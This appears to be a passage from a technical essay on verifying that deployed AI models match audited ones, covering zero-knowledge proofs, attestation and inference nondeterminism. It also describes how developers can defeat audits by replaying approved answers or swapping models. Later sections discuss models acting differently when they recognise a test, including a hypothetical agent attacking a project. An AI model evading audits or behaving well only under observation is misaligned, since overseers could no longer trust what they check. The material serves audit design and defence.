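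*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) builds on Yan and Zhang's scheme and works out the consequences for fairness audits. A company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the auditor's queries. It may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor wants to know how much the statistical parity gaps of two models consistent with the answers can differ. Each gap lies between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 2.

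If the model type can fit any pattern of decisions, the spread is exactly 2 − a − b, where a and b are the fractions of the two groups that the auditor has queried. Querying a tenth of each group leaves a spread of 1.8. Neither the answers nor the choice of people within each group affects the spread, because one answer from such a flexible model gives no information about any other. An adaptive audit therefore does no better than a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

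Less flexible models leave the company less room. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a lookup table that stores decisions for some of 1,000 inputs and returns 0 for the rest. If the table has 500 entries, the best possible audit of 300 inputs reduces the spread only to about 1. They also ran random audits of 10% of the inputs on linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, using three data sets. The spread grew with a model's ability to fit random labels and came close to 2 on two of the data sets. On the two larger data sets, linear models left the company very little room.

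If the model is simple enough, an auditor can do far better than random sampling. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on one feature, such as an applicant's postcode. Random testing takes on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, the same rule as before.

For a linear classifier, one query is enough to tell whether a feature matters if the developer also returns the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. The line between the two inputs points in the direction of the classifier's weights, so the feature matters exactly when the inputs differ in it. This works only if the developer's explanation is truthful and the auditor knows the model is linear. A large language model can probably learn any pattern of refusals on the million prompts, and for a model that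 flexible, random sampling is the best strategy.

A later paper, *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), gives a lower bound on how much unfairness a company can add after a limited audit. It assumes that the company can fit any decisions and wants to widen the parity gap in favour of one group. Ideally, the company would accept everyone it now rejects in the favoured group and reject everyone it now accepts in the other. If these changes would affect N people and the auditor checks B of them, the company can still add at least (N − B)/s to the parity gap, where s is the size of the larger group.

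With two groups of 500 and half of each accepted, N is 500. An audit of 100 people then lets the company add up to 0.8 to the gap, even if the auditor picks the people whose decisions the company most wants to change. A representative audit limits the company less, because some of its queries go to people whose decisions the company would have left alone. If the sample must have equal numbers from both groups and match the true gap to within 0.05, the company can add almost 0.9. In the experiments, companies limited to logistic regression or a neural network added less than these figures.

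A company can also leave its model unchanged and give the auditor false answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that in an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, two false answers hide a gap of 0.01. In their protocol, the company must first label a much larger set of inputs. The auditor then fetches the labels it wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor also plants a few inputs whose true answers it already knows.

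With 2,000 labelled inputs, about 220 false labels would be enough, by the formula, for a company to hide the same gap and pass 95% of the time. If the auditor plants five known answers and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the chance of catching the company rises from 2% to 37%. Nobody has proved that the company needs as many as 220 false labels, so the real improvement may be smaller. On real data sets, planting known answers often roughly doubled the chance of detection, as calculated with the same formula.

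Hiding the prompts helps in a fairness audit, where the company has to falsify many labels to be sure of passing, but it may not help at all in a comparison with an approved model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that if a company knows what answers the auditor considers plausible, it can always find answers that look both honest and fair. Here the auditor expects the approved model's answers, and a developer that built that model has them all. The developer can label the entire list with those answers, whatever the new model does, and every prompt the auditor fetches will match. The auditor could detect this only with answers it had collected from the new model as an ordinary customer.

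## When the developer may lie or swap the model

A developer that labels the whole list with the approved model's answers can defeat any audit in which the auditor sees only what the developer sends, not just a fairness-style audit. Longer messages and cleverer questions don't prevent this.

### The replay argument

Suppose the developer deploys a model with string x, while the approved reference model has a different string y. The developer built the reference model and still has it. The developer goes through the audit as an honest developer would, but uses y wherever the procedure calls for the new model's string.

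The auditor bases its verdict on the reference, its own random choices and the messages it receives, none of which depends on x. If the developer had honestly deployed a model with string y, the auditor would hold the same reference, make its random choices in the same way and receive messages computed from the same string by the same rules. Everything the auditor sees therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases, so the lying developer passes exactly as often as the honest one.

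Let α be the chance that the audit fails an honest developer whose models match, and β the chance that it passes a developer who cheats in this way. Then β = 1 − α, so the audit does no better than an auditor who ignores the messages and tosses a coin.

This argument holds for a transcript of any length. The developer can replay the full million-bit string, a 122-bit fingerprint at a freshly drawn point, or answers to questions the auditor makes up along the way. Limiting the developer's computing power doesn't help, because running the approved model takes no more computation than being honest. Once the fourth premise fails, an auditor who wants certainty still needs at least n bits, but no number of bits is enough.

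### A secret reference, or a second view of the model

The developer can replay y only if it knows y. Hiding the prompts until the audit doesn't keep y secret, because the developer can run the approved model on each prompt as it arrives. The reference itself has to be secret, as it might be if the regulator compared the update with another company's unreleased model.

If the reference were secret, the developer would have to guess its decisions. If it could predict each one with 99% accuracy, with independent errors, its chance of getting all one million right would be about one in 10^4,365. But an auditor who tolerated 10,000 changed decisions would pass those guesses about half the time. Secrecy also wouldn't stop a developer that had a matching model from presenting it at the audit and deploying a different one to customers.

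An auditor with its own access to the deployed system can check for a swapped model by posing as a customer, sending 688 random prompts from the list and comparing the decisions with the reference. If the swapped model disagrees with the reference on 1% of the list, the auditor will find at least one disagreement with 99.9% probability. If the developer routes only half of requests to the swapped model, the disagreement rate among replies falls to 0.5% and the auditor needs 1,379 prompts for the same probability.

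The developer must not be able to tell the auditor from other customers. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads before the regulators could find them.

### Custody of a copy

The developer could give the auditor a copy of the new model, which means sending 2 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model. The auditor can then run all million prompts itself instead of relying on reported answers, but it still has to check that customers get the same model. Its disguised queries can imitate real conversations instead of coming from the agreed list, because it can work out the copy's answer to any prompt. The developer has to trust the auditor with the entire model.

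Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft intended for agreements between rival states, proposes keeping the copy on the developer's site. Simple devices called network taps hash all traffic entering and leaving the AI servers, and the outside verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching traffic into a guarded, disconnected evaluation room. Computers there rerun the model and check that it produces the recorded replies.

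At least three sets of computers do this work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if their results match. The verifier learns little more than which hashes it challenged and whether they passed, though a machine made to fail on purpose can leak one bit each time. But both sides have to rely on guards, inspected cables and sealed rooms. The developer can't choose afterwards which traffic to show, because the hashes already fix it. By Cankaya's figures, if 0.1% of records were false, 3,000 random checks would catch at least one with 95% probability.

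### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment can tie a developer to one model without anyone else holding a copy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as com = Commit(h; ρ), where h is the model and ρ is a random string. In a simple version, the developer hashes the weight file and ρ together with a collision-resistant function and publishes the 256-bit result. The commitment is binding if the developer can't feasibly open it to a second model, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the first. Hiding requires the random string, because without it a competitor could hash a guessed model and compare the result with the commitment.

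In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond its truth. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one almost never can. Here the developer could prove that it knows a model and a random string that produce the published commitment, and that this model's decisions match the reference's on all million prompts.

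Replay is still possible after this step, because the developer can commit to the approved model, give a valid proof of agreement and then deploy something else. In the workflow that Luck and colleagues describe, the developer therefore also proves to each customer that the reply came from the committed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same idea, and the threats it lists include a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

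Customers don't need a proof of every reply if they can demand one after receiving it. The developer must then decide whether to swap the model before it knows which replies will be checked. If it swaps the model for 1% of replies, 688 random demands will almost certainly include at least one of those replies. A developer that doesn't produce a proof on demand should fail the check, since otherwise it could refuse whenever it had cheated.

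The customer also has to know exactly what text went into the model. Providers often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. The committed model might refuse a chemistry question under one system prompt and answer it under another, so the customer would learn little about refusals from a proof that left the system prompt hidden. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models in which the statement being proved covers the whole sequence of tokens. In this system the customer also sends a random number that fixes how the model picks its words, so the provider can't rerun a request until it gets a reply it prefers, although it could turn requests away until a convenient number arrives.

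This arrangement replaces trust in the developer with trust in the cryptographic assumptions, the program that checks the proofs, and a public registry that shows everyone the same commitment. Without the registry, the developer could show the auditor one commitment and its customers another.

### Why a short proof doesn't break the theorem

Cryptographic proofs can be much shorter than the computations they verify. *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 KB for each half of a transformer layer, regardless of the layer's width. If a proof of agreement on the million prompts were equally short, it would take about 30,000 bits, far fewer than the million bits that a certificate of sameness needs under the fooling-set theorem.

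The theorem applies to certificates that can never deceive the checkers. With only 2^30,000 possible proofs for 2^1,000,000 behaviours, some different behaviours must share a certificate, even if it includes the 256-bit commitment. Convincing proofs of false claims therefore exist, and the system is secure only if nobody can find one. This abandons the third premise, that the verdict is never wrong, and the sixth, that computation is unlimited.

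Random questions make it hard for a developer to produce a false proof that passes. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks these questions after the developer has committed to its intermediate results, and a false computation can pass on only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. To avoid the back-and-forth, systems such as Sable derive the questions by hashing everything the developer has sent so far. A cheating developer can then retry with slightly different messages, but must compute at least one hash for each attempt.

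For Sable, Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ under the idealised assumption that the hash behaves like a random function. The developer's chance of success grows at most in proportion to the number of hashes it computes. After 2⁶⁰ hashes, that chance would be at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in 9 trillion. A developer with unlimited time would eventually succeed.

### Commit first, then draw the prompts

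Luck and colleagues show that when the developer already knows the audit data, a result proved on that data need not hold on fresh data. Their models scored over 99% on the audit set and below 30% on new samples from the same distribution. The agreed list of a million prompts has the same weakness. A developer could train a model to match the reference on every listed prompt and behave differently everywhere else, and a proof covering the entire list would still be valid.

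Their repair changes the order of moves:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws independent test samples and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes the test on those samples.

The developer fixes the model before the samples are drawn, so the model can't depend on them and the usual sampling rules apply. To check that the model's error rate is at most t, the auditor measures it on n samples and accepts if the result is at most t + δ. The probability of rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most t is no more than 2e^(−2nδ²), and the same bound holds for accepting one whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, or 40,000 and δ = 0.01, both probabilities are below 0.1%. If the standard is 95% accuracy, a model with accuracy below 91% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing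 with the smaller sample.

The commitments in this result are only computationally binding, so in principle a developer could have two models for one commitment and open whichever suited the samples. Luck and colleagues handle this in the proof by rerunning a successful cheater on fresh samples. Either the cheater keeps passing with the same model, which is unlikely if the model is bad, or it opens the commitment to a second model and so breaks the commitment.

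To compare a model with an approved one, the auditor must be able to run the approved model on the new prompts, because a recorded string doesn't give the correct decisions for them. If the auditor accepts only a perfect match, 688 fresh prompts are again enough to catch a 1% disagreement. The guarantee now covers the distribution from which the auditor draws the prompts, not just a fixed list.

The auditor needs fresh samples for each update, as with the fingerprint's random point. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The papers often didn't say when the developer sees the audit data, or they suggested using public data sets.

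### What proofs of inference cost

Proofs of inference became much more practical in late 2026. Solberg's Sable proves every token of a reply from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, handles a model that uses 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

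In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead aims to prove replies without changing how the provider runs the model, including how it randomly chooses words. So far the full-scale timings are for small models. Proving is even slower on ordinary processors, where *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 16 tokens with 32 processor threads.

A method that needs less computation gives a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with one short value at its root. The provider then reveals randomly chosen parts for the customer to check. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. The customer can find errors only in the revealed parts, and sees the weights they contain.

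| Method | Model | Time to prove or commit | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | 9.2 seconds on one GPU, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB | Intended, but not fully proved |
| Random openings | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | Not in the opened parts |

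These figures cover different tasks, so the times don't show which system is faster. By default, FlashProve proves only the model's most likely next token, which would be enough for the million prompts if the model gave each decision as one token. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or whether the provider has cut a reply short. Sable checks both.

If each prompt and its reply took 4,096 tokens, proving all one million decisions with Sable would cost about $64,000 and take one GPU 2.9 years. Proving 688 of them would cost $44 and take under 18 hours. The 688 proofs would total 97 GB, which is larger than the model's weights at 16 bits per parameter. With FlashProve, proving a million 1,024-token windows would take about 107 days on one GPU.

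The number of bits is again a poor measure of what the auditor learns. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each Sable proof reveals random pieces of an encoded copy of them. Anyone with half of the encoded copy can reconstruct the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs are enough. The 688 proofs would reveal around 2.5% of the pieces, while a million separate proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

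Sable also requires the provider to serve a version of the model that computes only with integers. On a standard text collection, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Converting a model could therefore change some of its refusals even if the developer changed nothing else. To avoid mistaking the conversion for an update, the regulator would have to approve the integer version from the start.

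### Hardware attestation

Attestation avoids the computation needed to produce a proof, but requires the auditor to trust a chip. The processor hashes the program and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The message contains a 256-bit hash, a signature and certificates for the key, and is usually a few kilobytes long.

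If the update has new weights, the hash can't show that it behaves like the approved model. But the attested program could also run the new model on all million prompts, check its decisions against the reference and output one bit, which the chip would sign. The weights would never leave the developer's machine.

The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer, its suppliers and the chip's resistance to tampering by the developer, who owns the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's declared protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Cankaya argues that rival governments couldn't rely on such trust, and cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a chip by changing the chemical doping of its silicon, without adding circuits. A national regulator dealing with a domestic company might reasonably accept more risk.

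Replay is possible here too. A developer could keep one attested machine for the auditor and serve its customers from other machines. Preventing this would require attested machines to sign the replies that customers receive, and customers or the auditor to check some of the signatures.

### Secret checks and oblivious audits

The auditor can also catch false answers by planting questions with known answers, as in the fairness audits. Suppose the developer returns n answers, m of them altered, and the auditor knows the truth about k randomly chosen ones. If the developer doesn't know which ones, the first check finds an unaltered answer with probability (n − m)/n. If the first does, the second also does with probability (n − m − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The product of these k fractions is the probability that the auditor catches no altered answers.

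With ten answers, two altered and three checks, this is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%, so the auditor catches the developer 53% of the time. Each fraction is at most 1 − m/n, so the chance of detection is always at least

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

The developer may recognise some of the checks and answer them truthfully. If each check independently goes unrecognised with probability q, it catches an altered answer with probability qm/n. The probability that k checks catch at least one is then 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, the formula Godinot and colleagues use. If 10,000 of a million answers are altered, a 99.9% chance of detection takes about 690 checks if the developer recognises none, 860 if it recognises a fifth and 6,900 if it recognises nine tenths.

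The oblivious audit uses private retrieval to hide the auditor's choices. The developer first arranges its labels in a table and sends a digest that commits it to them. To fetch a label, the auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 marking the column it wants. The developer multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it and returns the encrypted result, which only the auditor can read. The auditor can later verify that the replies came from the committed table, so the developer can't change its labels during the audit.

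Each fetch from a 128 KiB table, which is slightly larger than a string of a million one-bit decisions, takes 8.2 KiB of traffic and about a millisecond. Fetching 688 decisions would therefore use 5.8 MB, about 46 times as much as sending the whole string, but the extra traffic hides from the developer which decisions the auditor chose.

The auditor can learn more than the labels it selects, contrary to what Godinot and colleagues say. Multiplying a table by a list with a single 1 produces a whole column, so the result contains every label in that column. If the million decisions formed a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a curious auditor could read 1,000 of them from one fetch and about half the table from 688 random fetches. A developer that wanted to keep the unselected labels private would need a stronger form of retrieval.

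The protocol relies on its encryption and on the auditor having true answers that the developer can't anticipate. Godinot and colleagues suggest collecting them from the provider's public interface or through crowdsourcing. When the audit compares the deployed model with an approved reference, the developer could report the reference's decisions throughout, and only answers from the deployed system can expose this. But the auditor already has the reference, so it could compare the same k customer answers directly with the reference's answers and find a difference with the same probability, without asking the developer for anything.

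## When outputs vary between runs, settings and versions

Comparing customers' answers with the reference works only if an unchanged model would give the reference's answers again. The fifth premise of the disclosure argument is that the same model always gives the same outputs. But in ordinary use, language models' answers vary from run to run, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Developers also keep updating models and connecting them to memory and tools.

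### Why one prompt gets many answers

For each token it writes, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software running the model usually turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit. Even then, the output can still differ between runs.

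In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time.

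The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use an order of addition suited to the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines points out that the server as a whole is still deterministic, because the same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but an auditor controls only its own requests.

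A rounding difference changes a token only when two candidates have nearly equal scores, but every later token is then generated from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then again on a server handling several at once. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most of the answers then differed again almost immediately.

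The one-bit decisions on the million prompts are less sensitive, because rewording an answer doesn't change them. But nearly balanced decisions can still vary between runs. If rounding decided 100 of the million like coin tosses, two runs of one model would disagree on about 50 prompts, and the probability that they agreed on all of them would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The 122-bit fingerprint test would then almost certainly reject an unchanged model. It also wouldn't show whether the two strings differed in 50 places or 500,000.

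### From equal strings to equal distributions

At temperatures above 0, a model has a probability of refusing each prompt, so an auditor would naturally ask whether two models have the same probabilities. Suppose the approved model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time and the update refuses it 80% of the time. The approved model has a 35% chance of refusing in all of ten runs, and the update has an 11% chance. An auditor who must never be wrong can't answer "same" or "different" after seeing the update refuse ten times, because either rate could have produced that result. More runs don't help, because both models can produce any sequence of decisions, of any length.

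An auditor who knows the approved model's rate and accepts a 0.1% chance of error either way needs about 470 runs to tell 90% from 80%, and about 36,000 to tell 90% from 89%. The number grows without limit as the two rates approach each other, so no finite sample can certify exact equality, even with errors allowed, and the auditor has to say how large a difference matters.

The developer could send the probabilities instead of samples. Behaviour would again be a fixed string, with 16 bits per prompt and up to 16 million bits in total, and the fooling-set bound would apply to it. But the developer would then disclose how close each decision was, and rounding could still change the last digits.

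*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for people who can see only a service's answers. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and averages this count over pairs within each collection and pairs with one answer from each. If both collections come from the same distribution, answers should be as similar between the collections as within them.

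For the single refusal decision, two runs of the approved model agree 82% of the time, two runs of the update agree 68% of the time, and one run of each agree 74% of the time. The test statistic is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, and it would be 0 if both models refused at the same rate. To check whether chance could produce a value this large, the user can pool the two collections, split the pool at random many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large.

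Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had watermarks in their output or had been quantised, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save money. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as different from the weights Meta had released. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of those.

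Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because at that sample size the test often misses real alterations, and it can't detect some differences at any sample size. Suppose one model writes AA or BB with equal probability, and another writes AB or BA with equal probability. The two never give the same answer, but each position holds A half the time in both, so the statistic is exactly 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate all distributions. They considered measures that can, but these had less power on small samples.

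### Removing the chance with a shared seed

Sampling software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the rest, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check that a provider is running the model it advertises.

Many inference programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. Suppose "refuse" has a logit of 2.0, "answer" has 1.5, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the model answers. An auditor with the weights and the seed gets the same totals, apart from rounding. If the provider reports a refusal, "refuse" is 0.1 short of the winning total, which rounding might explain. A shortfall of 3 would be much harder to explain. A method called Token-DiFR averages these shortfalls over many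 tokens, capping extreme values.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor, though for one Qwen model the figure ranged from 95% to 100% depending on the hardware and software. A 4-bit version of that model still matched on 93% of tokens, so a single token is weak evidence of which version is running. With 300 tokens, the method separates 4-bit from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random 4-bit batch looks more suspicious than a random honest one more than 99.9% of the time. When the auditor allows fewer than 1% false alarms, the corresponding score is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

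A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens but requires the provider to disclose more. The provider compresses the model's internal activations into a few numbers, using random directions that the auditor also knows, and sends the numbers with the text. The auditor runs the model on the same text, computes the same numbers and compares them with the provider's. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and four are enough when false alarms must stay below 1%.

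The reported message sizes are for a subtler change, in which the provider stores the model's intermediate results at lower precision. Detecting it with an AUC of 0.999 took about 0.3 bytes per token when the provider and auditor used the same type of GPU. When the Qwen model ran on one type and the auditor used another, it took 7.25 bytes, or 58 bits, per token, though a token may express only a one-bit decision. With Token-DiFR, the provider sends only the tokens, but the auditor must know the seed.

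Both versions require the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models or if the developer gives them a copy. Activation fingerprints show that the activations fit the text, but a provider could generate the text some other way and run the right model over it afterwards. Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens.

Shared seeds would also reduce the number of runs needed to compare an update with the approved model. With two possible decisions, models that refuse 90% and 80% of the time decide differently on exactly 10% of seeds, because the same random numbers push both models toward the same decision. Identical models never differ, apart from rounding. An auditor who runs the approved model on the same seeds therefore needs 66 runs, instead of about 470, for a 99.9% chance of seeing a difference. For refusal rates of 90% and 89%, the auditor needs 688 runs instead of 36,000.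 This reduction depends on the developer using the seeds it receives.

### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Rounding differences disappear if the kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel.

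Making one request repeatable can slow the server for everyone who shares it. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, always adding in the same order. If a recomputed token differs, the system goes back and continues from that point. For more than half of the requests, the system never had to go back.

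*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and controls the batch size. Most kernels change their order of addition only when the batch size changes, so CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels, which can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%.

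Other things besides batch size vary on a server. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random numbers always get bitwise identical logits at every position that both outputs reach. They tested two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes meant to guarantee repeatable outputs. With one common attention kernel, both modes gave matching results in every comparison on a Llama model, but not on Google's Gemma3-4B.

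| What changed between the two runs | vLLM, ordinary mode | vLLM, batch-invariant mode | SGLang, deterministic mode | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 70 of 296 match | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| How the server split up a long prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Whether the model wrote the text or read it back | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
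| Whether the server reused stored results | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The third row matters most for an audit, because an auditor who checks a finished answer usually has the model read it back. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the chosen token, so these figures overstate how often answers would differ. Vosti, the inference program that Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has a computer-checked proof that scheduling and stored results don't affect the logits, given certain assumptions about the kernels and the compiler. It is still slower than the ordinary modes. The guarantee covers only repeatability, and Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

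Vosti and CoRun make their guarantees for a fixed set of hardware and software, so an auditor with different GPUs needs another method. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduces outputs exactly without special kernels by emulating one type of NVIDIA GPU on another. The auditor needs the right details of how the server executed the request, so the developer has to disclose more. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run produces the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, but its core matrix operations are several times slower than the usual ones.

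Once the arithmetic is repeatable, even a model that samples is a fixed function of the prompt and the seed, so the fifth premise holds again. With 32-bit seeds, the string to be compared grows to about 4.3 billion decisions for each prompt, or 4.3 × 10¹⁵ for the whole list. But for the trillion-parameter model, certainty never requires more than about 16 trillion bits, because the developer could send the weight file instead.

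### When a model recognises a test

A model can give repeatable outputs and still mislead an auditor. Suppose it refuses a chemistry question when the surrounding text looks like an evaluation and answers it when the text looks like a customer's conversation. The model is a fixed function of its full input, which includes the surrounding text, so the fifth premise holds, and a certificate of agreement on the tested inputs is correct. But the auditor can't infer from it that the two models also agree on the inputs customers send.

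With two kinds of surrounding text, the million prompts become two million inputs, and a test that uses only one kind covers half of them. Testing more prompts with that same kind of text reveals nothing about the other half. Srivastava's rare-trigger bounds describe the same problem, here with zero chance of meeting a trigger in testing. The auditor's prompts would have to pass for real use, which a long run of isolated questions about dangerous topics doesn't much resemble.

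Signs that a model has recognised a test are easy to misread. Suppose an AI agent attacks a software project during a test. When the testers replay the scenario and tell the model that its target is a real person with no part in the test, it attacks just as often. Newer models attack less often, and their outputs more often state that they are being tested.

The two trends wouldn't establish that the newer models behaved well because they had noticed the test. Better training could have reduced the attacks while the models also became more likely to comment on their situation. A model might comment that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, or it might recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it.

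Comparing runs within one model has the same weakness. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs in which its output mentions a test and in 30% of the others. Recognising the test might make it attack less often, or the more artificial versions of the scenario might be both easier to recognise and less likely to prompt an attack. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and randomly vary only the signs of testing. If attacks are more frequent without the signs, the signs affect behaviour, regardless of what the model writes about them.

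The replay in the first example is roughly this kind of experiment, because it repeats the same scenario with an added statement about the target. Its result would be evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, unless the model didn't believe the statement. It would be weaker evidence about the opposite worry, that a model behaves well because it expects someone to be watching.

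Auditors may find such experiments harder to interpret in future. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's website, draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, non-profits and universities. It examines five sources of evidence about AI systems, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations, and concludes that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode without effective intervention. A model that suspects a test is most likely to say so in its written reasoning. If models stopped writing such remarks, auditors would not know whether the suspicion, or its effect on behaviour, had gone too.

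### Changes after the audit

A certificate also stops being valid when the model changes, and customers often can't tell when that happens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks cost very little because they compared only the probabilities reported for a single token. When asked about suspected earlier changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for models with public weights.

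Checking 189 services every hour for four months takes more than half a million checks, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce over 25,000 false alarms. The study therefore reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which are test statistics whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. An auditor can multiply them together as evidence arrives and stop at any time.

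Suppose the approved model refuses a borderline prompt half the time and the auditor suspects the rate has risen to 60%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each refusal and by 0.8 after each answer. If the rate is still 50%, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how many runs the auditor does. If the rate is 60%, the score typically reaches 1,000 after about 340 runs.

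B3IT, a system the same paper discusses, looks for prompts on which several tokens are nearly tied, because a small change to the model can then change which token it outputs. Rounding noise can have the same effect, so the auditor has to measure how much an unchanged service varies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether the model's parameters are the same at two times, and lists changes to the system prompt among the modifications to detect. Outputs can't reveal a parameter change that leaves behaviour the same, such as rescaling a hidden unit.

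### Updates that preserve an audited property

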